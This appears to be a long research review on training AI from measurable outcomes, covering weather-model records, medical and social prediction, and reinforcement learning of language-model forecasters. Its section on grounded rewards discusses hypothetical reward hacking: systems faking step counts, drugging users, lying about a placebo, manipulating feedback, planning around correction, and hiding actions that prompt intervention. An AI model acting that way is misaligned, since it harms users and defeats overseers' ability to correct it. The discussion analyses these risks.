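| WeatherNext 2 | 24% lower | 9–17% |
| GenCast, operational version | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| IFS, uncorrected | — | 39–45% |

On 19 July 2022, during the European heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the IFS ensemble had predicted, even 12 hours ahead, but the learned models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for records were also well calibrated overall. Records happened 0.97 times as often as it predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected IFS predicted.

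The third row suggests that the learned models owe part of their lead to correcting simple, repeated errors, since a statistical formula could close more than half of the gap in Brier score. The test covered one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since improved the resolution of its ensemble. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) provides similar evidence. It estimates how accurate single forecasts could be after the best possible statistical correction, and by that estimate GraphCast did better than the IFS's high-resolution forecast on every kind of record, variable and forecast length in the study.

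Weather that sets a local record may still resemble examples in the training data of a model that trains on the whole world. The data may include no 40 °C day in London, but it includes 40 °C days in many other places. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on how far learned models can go beyond their training data, and they leave open how well these models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall.

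Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine-learned model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained Nvidia's FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but it couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success with Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins. For a storm stronger than any on record, it would have no such examples to learn from. A physical model would at least apply the same equations to that storm, although its approximations for clouds and rain are also based on familiar weather.

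## Which features made these successes possible?

The systems for games, proteins and weather all learned from a large supply of answers that a program could score. The information each system received also largely determined the right answer. The fields differed in most other ways. For example, only the game programs used self-play, so a system can outdo people without it.

### Games, proteins and weather compared

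| | Go and chess | Proteins | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Rules of the game | Structures measured in laboratories | Observations combined with a physical model |
| Amount of feedback | 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longer run | About 100,000 proteins with known structures | About 57,000 global states for one recent model |
| Time to get one new answer | Minutes | Months or years | Hours to days |
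| Simulator | Exact and cheap | None that produced the labels | A physical model helped to produce the record |
| Closed domain | Yes | Partly: sequences and atoms are specified, but surroundings vary | No, though the grid and variables are fixed |
| Underlying laws | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, but the climate is changing |
| Form of the output | A move and a forecast of the result | Positions of atoms, with confidence scores | Numbers on a grid, often as an ensemble |
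| Match between score and goal | Exact for winning under the chosen rules | Close for shape, weaker for function | Close, but squared error favours blurred forecasts |

AlphaFold had no opponent, and its labels came from laboratories rather than a simulator. The weather models' training data came partly from a physics simulator, but the models learned from that data without trying out actions. Two of the three successes therefore came from training on existing data, which is also how language models are pretrained.

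Fast feedback matters less when an archive of past results exists. A laboratory may spend a year determining one protein structure, but AlphaFold was trained on structures collected over decades. Delay becomes a problem for questions such as the long-term effects of a new drug. If nobody has taken the drug for thirty years, there is no record of what it does after thirty years, and more computing power can't produce one.

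The features that all three did share are less dramatic:

- A program could score an output without asking anyone's opinion of it.
- There were thousands of scored examples or more, covering much of what the system would later face.
- The input went a long way towards determining the answer.
- The laws behind the answers stayed the same, so old examples remained useful.
- Outputs had a fixed form, which made them easy to compare with the truth.
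- A better score usually meant a better result for the people who wanted to use the system.
- The system couldn't raise its score by tampering with the answer.

Two of these features are easy to overlook. One is the fixed form of the answers, which lets a program compare them. It can subtract one temperature from another, but two good accounts of why a war began may have almost no wording in common. The other is that the systems couldn't tamper with the results used to score them. AlphaFold couldn't alter a crystal structure, and a weather model can't change the weather. A Go program does influence the result of its games, but only through legal moves.

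Three successes can't show which of these features were necessary. They also had other things in common, including large neural networks, a lot of computing power and a research team at DeepMind. Medicine and social science provide more cases, including some failures.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Medicine allows a fairly direct comparison of training signals, because the same X-ray can be labeled with both a doctor's reading and the patient's own report of pain. Hospitals store many X-rays with doctors' readings, but X-rays matched with pain scores are much harder to find.

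*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses a 2021 experiment by Pierson and colleagues on knee osteoarthritis as its case study. Radiologists usually grade the disease from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Many patients with low grades have severe pain, and Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause could be something outside the knee, such as stress, or something inside it that the grades don't measure.

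To find out, the researchers trained a network to predict a patient's pain score from an X-ray. The score runs from 0 for the worst pain to 100 for none. They trained the network on 25,049 examples from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 examples from 1,295 other patients.

In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions instead reduced it to 6.1 points, 43% less than the original. The network had found signs of pain in the X-rays that the standard grades left out. A network trained only to reproduce the grades would not have been rewarded for finding them, and if it had reproduced the grades perfectly, adjusting for its predictions would have left the gap at 9.7 points.

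This is good evidence that the choice of signal can matter even when the images are the same, but it isn't a clean comparison of outcomes with human judgement. Radiologists grade damage and don't try to predict pain. The researchers also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

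The result also depended on whose outcomes were in the training data. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network's predictions explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size. KataGo had a similar problem with loops of stones, which rarely appeared in its training.

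A pain score counts as an outcome even though it is a person's report, because the patients were describing their knees rather than rating the network's output. Silver and Sutton make the same distinction. They count a person's report of whether a cake they ate was tasty as a signal from the environment, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe.

### Heart attacks and missing outcomes

Outcomes are harder to use when people decide which ones to record. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) presents Obermeyer's work with Sendhil Mullainathan on emergency patients who might be having a heart attack. Obermeyer says that up to 90% of the tests on these patients are wasted, yet missed heart attacks remain the leading malpractice claim.

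In their 2022 study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk, then compared its estimates with doctors' decisions and with what happened to the patients afterwards. Doctors tested many patients with a low predicted risk, who rarely benefited. They also left some high-risk patients untested, and some of them later had serious heart problems or died. Obermeyer proposes testing fewer low-risk patients and giving some of those tests to high-risk patients whom doctors now miss, which could lower costs and improve care.

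A test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Suppose an algorithm rates a patient as high-risk, but the doctor notices that the patient looks well and sends them home. Like the successful trader in Douglas and colleagues' example, the doctor may have been right for a reason that never entered the record. But if untested patients with high predicted risk often return later with heart trouble, the doctors probably weren't relying on better information.

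Someone also has to decide what counts as a heart attack in the data. Physiologically, a heart attack is a blockage that starves part of the heart muscle of blood. Hospital records have no column for this, but they do contain levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and readings of the heart's electrical activity. Obermeyer asks which of these a system is predicting, because it will learn to predict that variable rather than the blockage.

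Predicting a badly chosen variable can do real damage, even when the variable is a recorded fact and nobody misjudges an output. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study of an algorithm for allocating health resources, which found that using health costs as the measure could put Black patients at a disadvantage. If one of two equally sick patients has had less access to care, that patient will have cost less, so an accurate prediction of costs will make the patient look healthier.

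### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge gave hundreds of researchers recorded outcomes, automatic scoring and rich data, but their predictions were still poor. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The variables came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and from tests and home visits.

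Teams had to predict six things about the families when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had faced eviction or material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They received the answers for half of the families to train on. The organisers kept back the answers for some of the other families for a final evaluation, so this was a blind test like CASP. 160 teams made valid submissions, many of them using machine learning.

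The organisers scored predictions with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual outcome for a family, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. Even at 0.23, the typical error was only about 12% smaller than from guessing the average, because squared errors were 23% smaller and the square root of 0.77 is about 0.88.

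Salganik and colleagues compared the submissions with a simple statistical model that used four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This model did better than many of the submissions and only slightly worse than the best.

### When the inputs don't determine the answer

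Such results occur partly because two families can look the same in the data and still have different futures. Suppose two children have identical records at age nine, and at 15 one has a grade average of 3.4 and the other 2.6. As with the cold front, predicting the average, 3.0, minimises squared error, which is then 0.16 for each child. Training on a million pairs with the same split won't change the best prediction or its error.

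In general, if x is the information a model receives and f(x) is its prediction, then

average squared error = average of Var(y | x) + average of (f(x) − E[y | x])².

E[y | x] is the average outcome among cases with the same information, and Var(y | x) is how much the outcomes in those cases vary. More examples, better networks and longer training can bring a model's predictions closer to E[y | x], but Var(y | x) stays the same until someone supplies different information.

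In Go, the position and the rules completely determine the result of perfect play. Usually, a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and today's weather largely determines tomorrow's. But a child's life at 15 depends partly on things that happen after the last interview, such as a parent's illness or a new teacher, and partly on things no interviewer asked about.

Salganik and colleagues found that the teams' predictions in the challenge were much closer to one another than to the truth, despite the variety of methods. The error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. Nearly every team did badly on the same children, often those with unusually high or low grades. This suggests that the error came from missing information, but it could also mean that all the teams had too little data. They had known outcomes for only about 2,100 families, and six times as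 many variables as families.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes a later contest with data on far more people. Models, including a fine-tuned language model, trained on government records of 4 million people to predict who would have a child. In a test on another million people, the best F1 score was 0.59. F1 combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, so a model with 59% on both would score 0.59. Most models beat a simple formula based on facts such as age and education, so the extra data helped somewhat.

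The contest also had a part based on surveys that asked people whether they intended to have children. Models in this part did little better than a formula that used only those stated intentions, and two models did substantially worse when the researchers retrained them without the intentions. People's intentions were apparently difficult to reconstruct from the rest of the survey data.

The six outcomes in the original challenge may also have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) covers a wider range, using millions of models, with thousands for each outcome. Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and the best models predicted only slightly better than an extremely simple benchmark. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) concludes that researchers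 should expect such results for many life outcomes, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

These results show that recorded outcomes are not enough, though they don't prove that the outcomes are unpredictable in principle. The Fragile Families organisers, for example, left out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and some of it might have improved the predictions.

There can also be true things to say about individual cases that no one can predict. Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data, and Salganik and colleagues consider several ways to reconcile that work with the poor predictions. One possibility is that social scientists understand less than they thought. Another is that understanding can consist of accurate descriptions and knowledge of causes, even if these don't let anyone predict what will happen to a particular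 child. It can be true that losing a job makes eviction more likely, even if no one can tell which families will be evicted. A model trained to predict evictions might learn that job loss and eviction are correlated, but its score wouldn't show whether one causes the other.

### Sutton's verification principle

Long before these systems existed, Sutton (2001) argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that the ability to check an answer matters most. Sutton proposed that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its mistakes, and the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor. Sutton's slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head."

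Deep Blue passed this test in part. It could verify by search that a move led to a good position, but it never assessed its method for deciding which positions were good. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved its own method for deciding this. Large databases of facts that people had typed in were at the other extreme. Such a database could contain the statement that birds have wings, but it could not check whether the statement was true.

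Verifying a statement can be far more complicated than making it. In a note written a day earlier, Sutton imagines a robot that recognises doorways by sight. If it tries to go through one and can't, it has evidence of a mistake, but it won't learn anything unless it has a procedure for noticing the failure and correcting itself. Similarly, a robot that can measure whether it has managed to sit down can improve its ability to recognise things to sit on without being told which objects are chairs.

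The later successes support a weaker version of this principle. A program could automatically compare AlphaFold's predictions with laboratories' measurements, and that was enough, even though AlphaFold can't run an experiment to check a structure. Language models fit the principle less well, since they learned far more from text than any person could monitor, and did so without verifying it.

But their errors show what Sutton was worried about. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* reports that the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some large errors and many subtle ones that only he would have noticed. Some of the sources it cited didn't support the text. The facts of Bray's life are as definite as the position of an atom, but no archive holds them in a form that a program could use to score the biography.

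Other claims would be slow to check even with a suitable procedure. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which can be proposed in a sentence but would take years to test for whether it is good for people in general. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a proposed solution to a hard competition maths problem takes a moment to check. The Protein Data Bank in effect served as an answer key, though it was very expensive to build.

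### Etzioni's doubt

In 2017 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted that AlphaGo Zero's success would extend far beyond games. According to Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, he expected the approach to fail on less well-structured problems, such as understanding language and controlling robots. These problems have a more complicated range of possible situations and no clear objective for a system to pursue.

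Language turned out to be easier to learn than this suggests, but developers used a different method. Pretraining gave networks a clear objective, though meeting it doesn't require the words to be true.

Silver and Sutton point to mathematics as a field where reinforcement learning has worked beyond games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people. It then generated a hundred million more, with a program checking every step. AlphaProof showed that more of human thought can be put into a checkable form than board games might suggest. It didn't refute Etzioni's point about unclear objectives, because formal mathematics is a closed domain with an exact score.

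### Grounded rewards and their critics

Silver and Sutton want to go much further by using *grounded rewards*, signals from the environment that measure the effects of a system's actions. A system looking for stronger materials could be rewarded for their measured strength, and one that teaches Spanish for a student's exam results. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on related ideas. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that the company raised around a billion dollars in its first round of funding.

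They accept that a single signal won't capture everything a user wants, so they suggest a second network that combines several signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user then complains of exhaustion, the network could give less weight to steps and more to sleep. A small amount of user feedback could thus determine what the system aims for, while measurements would provide most of its training.

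The main objection is that a measurement can improve while the thing people care about does not. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, notes that a system rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes hours of sleep, drugging the user would raise it. A system rewarded when its student passes a Spanish exam could bribe the examiner.

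Such rewards, like clicks on a headline, can favour false statements. Suppose a health assistant tells an anxious user that a sugar pill is a powerful sleeping drug, and the user sleeps better as a result. The improvement is real and the sleep tracker records it correctly, so training makes the assistant more likely to repeat the lie. The signal is independent of human judgement, but it measures how well the user sleeps, not whether the assistant's statements are true.

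In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that people could give feedback when something starts to go wrong. He says a system that responded to signs of distress would change course before it did serious harm. He doesn't claim to have a full solution and says the problem needs an enormous amount of research. The paper similarly argues that developers can often correct a bad reward step by step, as people do when they see someone gaming a target, though there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

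Byrnes replies that feedback is one more measurement, and that a sufficiently capable system could pressure people into giving positive feedback or manipulate them into showing fewer signs of distress. Letting a network choose among many combinations of signals doesn't help if every combination would be dangerous to maximise. Byrnes agrees that developers can usually fix today's systems by switching them off and changing the reward, but expects this to stop working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it.

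One counterargument is that a system won't be able to coerce anyone early in training, while its goals are still forming. If clumsy attempts at manipulation earn bad feedback at that stage, the system may never favour manipulation. This depends on people noticing the attempts, so it is least convincing for subtle falsehoods. A user who believes the story about the sleeping drug has no reason to complain.

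*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post otherwise sympathetic to Silver and Sutton, adds that their proposal doesn't explain which signal should take priority when two conflict. It also argues that reducing an event to a single number loses much of what a system could learn from it. When code fails a test, the reward may record only the failure, while an error message can show where the fault is and a colleague can explain why it happened. A system that keeps adapting could also learn which actions make people intervene, and hide those actions.

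AlphaFold and the weather models avoided most of these problems because they predicted things they couldn't influence. A sleep assistant, by contrast, influences the person whose sleep determines its reward. A language model rewarded only for accurately forecasting events it can't influence would be much more like a weather model in this respect.

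## Can language models learn to predict events from how events turn out?

Language models can learn to forecast events by training on how earlier events turned out, which makes their probabilities more accurate. Forecasting is the closest thing in language to AlphaFold's blind tests, because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked, and the outcome later settles it regardless of what anyone thinks of the forecast. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones, but this seems to be due more to stronger general models and faster research than to training on outcomes.

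### One round of training

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business. To create each question, they chose a cutoff date, and a program used news articles from before that date to write about an event that might happen later. Qwen received the question and articles from before the cutoff, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability, four times for each question. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later articles to decide whether the event had happened. Gemini never saw the forecasts, and training didn't change it.

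Each forecast p earned a reward of log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't. This log score is a proper scoring rule and is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed. It penalizes confident mistakes severely. A forecast of 99% for an event that doesn't happen scores −4.6, while a forecast of 60% scores −0.9.

The rest of the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the procedure that developers use for sums and code with checkable answers. The program subtracts the average reward of the four forecasts from each one's reward to get its weight. If the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the weights are:

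| Forecast | Weight if the event happens | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| 60% | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| 70% | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| 80% | +0.22 | −0.50 |

A positive weight makes everything the model wrote to reach that forecast more likely, including the reasoning, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. A single event teaches the model little, because 80% may have been a good forecast for something that didn't happen. But over thousands of questions, the most reward goes to habits that produce probabilities matching how often such events occur.

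The usual version of GRPO also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that this can make a model aim for the wrong probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the model's forecasts are 60% and half are 80%. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared error, a forecast of 80% beats the group's average by 0.06 if the event happens and falls short of it by 0.14 if it doesn't. Its expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, so training favours neither forecast. This is right, because both are equally far from 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both the 0.06 and the 0.14 into 1, so the expected advantage of saying 80% becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

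Ye and colleagues found this when they trained models with and without the division. The models trained with it picked the right outcome about as often as those trained without it, but their probabilities became too extreme. Turtel and colleagues also left the division out.

### Keeping the future out

If a model can look up or recall an outcome, this training will reward it for doing that instead of forecasting. Turtel and colleagues gave their model only articles published by the cutoff date and excluded any with a missing or unclear date. They also used only events that happened after the model's pretraining text ended. The training questions date from July 2024 to January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so this safeguard depends on that text having ended well before the release. Ye and colleagues' approach was safer because they trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with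 106 billion parameters, only on events after its release. The model could search an archive of dated news, but a program hid every article published after the forecast date.

Searching the live web about past events is riskier, because today's pages often mention the outcome. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used three filters. The first blocked prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices show how likely they collectively think each outcome is. The second removed pages and lines with dates after the cutoff. For the third, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, judged whether each remaining search result gave the answer away.

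Such filters can also remove evidence that a forecaster would have had at the time. One test question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. When Claude Opus 4.5 tried to open a Wikipedia page on the negotiations, the filter rejected the page because it contained a later date. Two of the model's three searches returned no results.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got around the problem by asking about events that hadn't happened yet, so no web page could contain the answers. At eight o'clock each evening, a program gave a model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85 °F. The model had to search the web at least once before answering. The following evening, the program looked up the results, calculated the rewards and updated the model. But the model could still read prediction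 markets, so it may have learned partly to find and copy other people's forecasts.

### What the training improved

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 later questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training lowered its average Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, a fall of 27%. An untrained model of the same generation with 235 billion parameters scored 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.239, so the improvement didn't come from averaging out random variation.

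Training also improved calibration. Expected calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. This measure groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the events happened. But the model had a lot of room to improve, because before training its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by saying 50% every time. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, which runs a platform for generating this kind of training data.

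Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. On a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, the trained models sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the right format, because a model that failed to give a valid probability received the lowest possible reward.

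Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and tested it on 265 later ones. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the same tools and cost about 20 times as much to run. This is weak support for the paper's claim of a win over leading models, because a difference of 0.002 is far too small to mean anything with 265 questions. Both models also did worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25, and worse than Polymarket's own prices, which scored 0.189. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues chose ones on which the market was undecided and hid the prices from the models.

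Comparing the trained model with its untrained version is more informative. Expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to almost 100%. The trained model also made fewer search attempts per question, 2.25 instead of 3.8.

Ye and colleagues had only 1,028 training events, also from Polymarket, but they had the model forecast each one on several dates, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its values are higher. On 230 later events, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.771. Training with only one date per event gave a score of 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks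 ahead.

The trained model was still less accurate than the crowd. Averaged on a log scale, it gave the actual outcome about two thirds as much probability as the crowd did, up from about half before training.

Training could have helped the model find better articles or make better use of the ones it found. To separate these effects, Ye and colleagues saved the articles found by the trained and untrained versions, then had several models forecast from each set without further searching.

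| Model making the forecast | With the untrained model's articles | With the trained model's articles | With no articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

The trained model's articles improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained version of GLM-4.5-Air scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, so most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of that advantage remained when neither version had any articles, which suggests that training had partly corrected general habits, such as overconfidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, which Ye and colleagues had not trained, scored 0.623 with the worse set of articles, about the same as the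 trained model with the better set. Switching to a stronger model therefore helped about as much as all of the training.

### AI and the best human forecasters

None of these four experiments compared the trained models with expert forecasters. The best evidence for that comparison comes from public tournaments and benchmarks, where the AI entrants are usually more elaborate systems built by forecasting companies and hobbyists.

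One of the benchmarks, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with parity, but they don't rule out a modest gap.

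The comparison is also indirect. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

Another dispute is about the kinds of question ForecastBench asks. Some come from data series such as share prices, where a computer can easily calculate how often something has happened before. Others come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of this second group are data questions too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It adds that an AI system may do well by copying market prices, since the forecasts of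 an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had followed them almost exactly. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells human forecasts, but both points are reasonable.

Metaculus runs a more direct test in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots answer the same questions. The professionals' forecasts are hidden from the bots. The bot team's score on a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is

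100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

and a negative average means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
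| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. For the spring tournament's 99 shared questions, Metaculus reports a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, their margin was often larger.

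*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784). The bots clearly caught up between mid-2025 and early 2026, but there is no good evidence that they have gained since. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, while in summer only four did.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, though the claim that they equal them is easier to defend. There is less evidence that they outdo the pooled knowledge of everyone working on a question, which is the highest of the three standards for "superhuman". When Afifi and colleagues let models see market prices, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market, and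 no model reliably improved on the market.

### Where the gains came from

A bot's place in a tournament doesn't show how much training on outcomes contributed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce a final probability. None of these steps requires training on outcomes. Mantic, whose bot was on the Metaculus team in spring, has published research on such training, but the tournament results don't show how much it helped.

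Better general models improve forecasts. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots, which used nearly the same method with different models. In eight cases it entered the same model at two levels of reasoning effort, and the higher level scored better every time. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with high effort and 4.6 with the standard setting. When Metaculus surveyed the people who had entered bots, the ten highest-placed respondents had all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in their final forecasts.

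Forecasts also depend on scaffolding, the program that organises a model's searches, prompts and repeated forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Forecaster de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks that speed is AI's main advantage over people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville says that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but a fast system can do that analysis.

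Training and research also seem to help each other. Afifi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Jeen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score by 7 points when it had research material, but by only 3 when it didn't. Other people's forecasts helped even more. Hiding the market price from leading models worsened their Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any training effect Afifi and colleagues measured.

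The controlled comparisons therefore show that training on outcomes helps, mostly with calibration and mostly for models that started out as poor forecasters. They don't show that this training brought AI level with the best human forecasters. The general models behind the tournament bots did learn from outcomes in a looser sense, since pretraining text includes decades of news, with both speculation about events and later reports of how they turned out. As with Brahe's records, it is hard to separate imitating text from learning from the world.

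### Waiting for answers, and disagreeing about them

A forecasting model has to wait for an event or use events that have already happened, whereas AlphaGo Zero could play a game and learn the result within minutes. Past events work only if they happened after the model's pretraining text ends, so each time developers switch to a newer model, they can no longer use many of their old questions. Han and colleagues asked only about the next day, while Afifi and colleagues used cutoffs 7 to 90 days before the answer.

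The supply of questions is small too. The training sets of resolved questions described here have about 1,000 to 10,000 events, while AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games. A program can write many more questions from the news, but they often depend on one another. If a party unexpectedly wins an election, that one result may settle a hundred questions about seats, ministers and share prices.

Some questions never get a clear answer. Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Han and colleagues couldn't retrieve an answer on time for about 36% of theirs, because the source was late or the event had been postponed or cancelled. They dropped those questions, and training on the rest could teach a model that events happen on schedule more often than they do. Turtel and colleagues also dropped questions that Gemini couldn't settle with high confidence. For the rest,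 their ground truth was one model's reading of news reports, which is less direct evidence than a laboratory's measurement of a protein.

Even a clear answer can depend on how the question is worded. The question about a diplomatic meeting with Iran counted only meetings that Trump attended in person. In one run, the model that Afifi and colleagues had trained raised its forecast from 8% to 75% when it found a report of negotiations, then lowered it to 20% because the talks were going through intermediaries. The answer was no. Forecasting it well took some knowledge of diplomacy and careful reading of the rules.

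Conditional questions are harder to score. Alexander gives the example of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The election will have only one result, so nobody will see what the market would have done after the other. A forecaster can be scored on the prediction for the result that happens, but not on the estimate of how much a Democratic win changes the chance of a crash.

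### How many questions does it take to find the better forecaster?

Luck makes it surprisingly hard to tell good forecasters apart. Suppose that every event in a test has a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster leads by 0.07. When it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster trails by 0.13. The average lead is

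0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The result of a single question varies much more than that. The two possible leads, 0.07 and −0.13, are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.092. Over n independent questions, the average lead has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.092/√n. Researchers often want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously, which here means that

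0.01 = 2 × 0.092/√n, so n ≈ 340.

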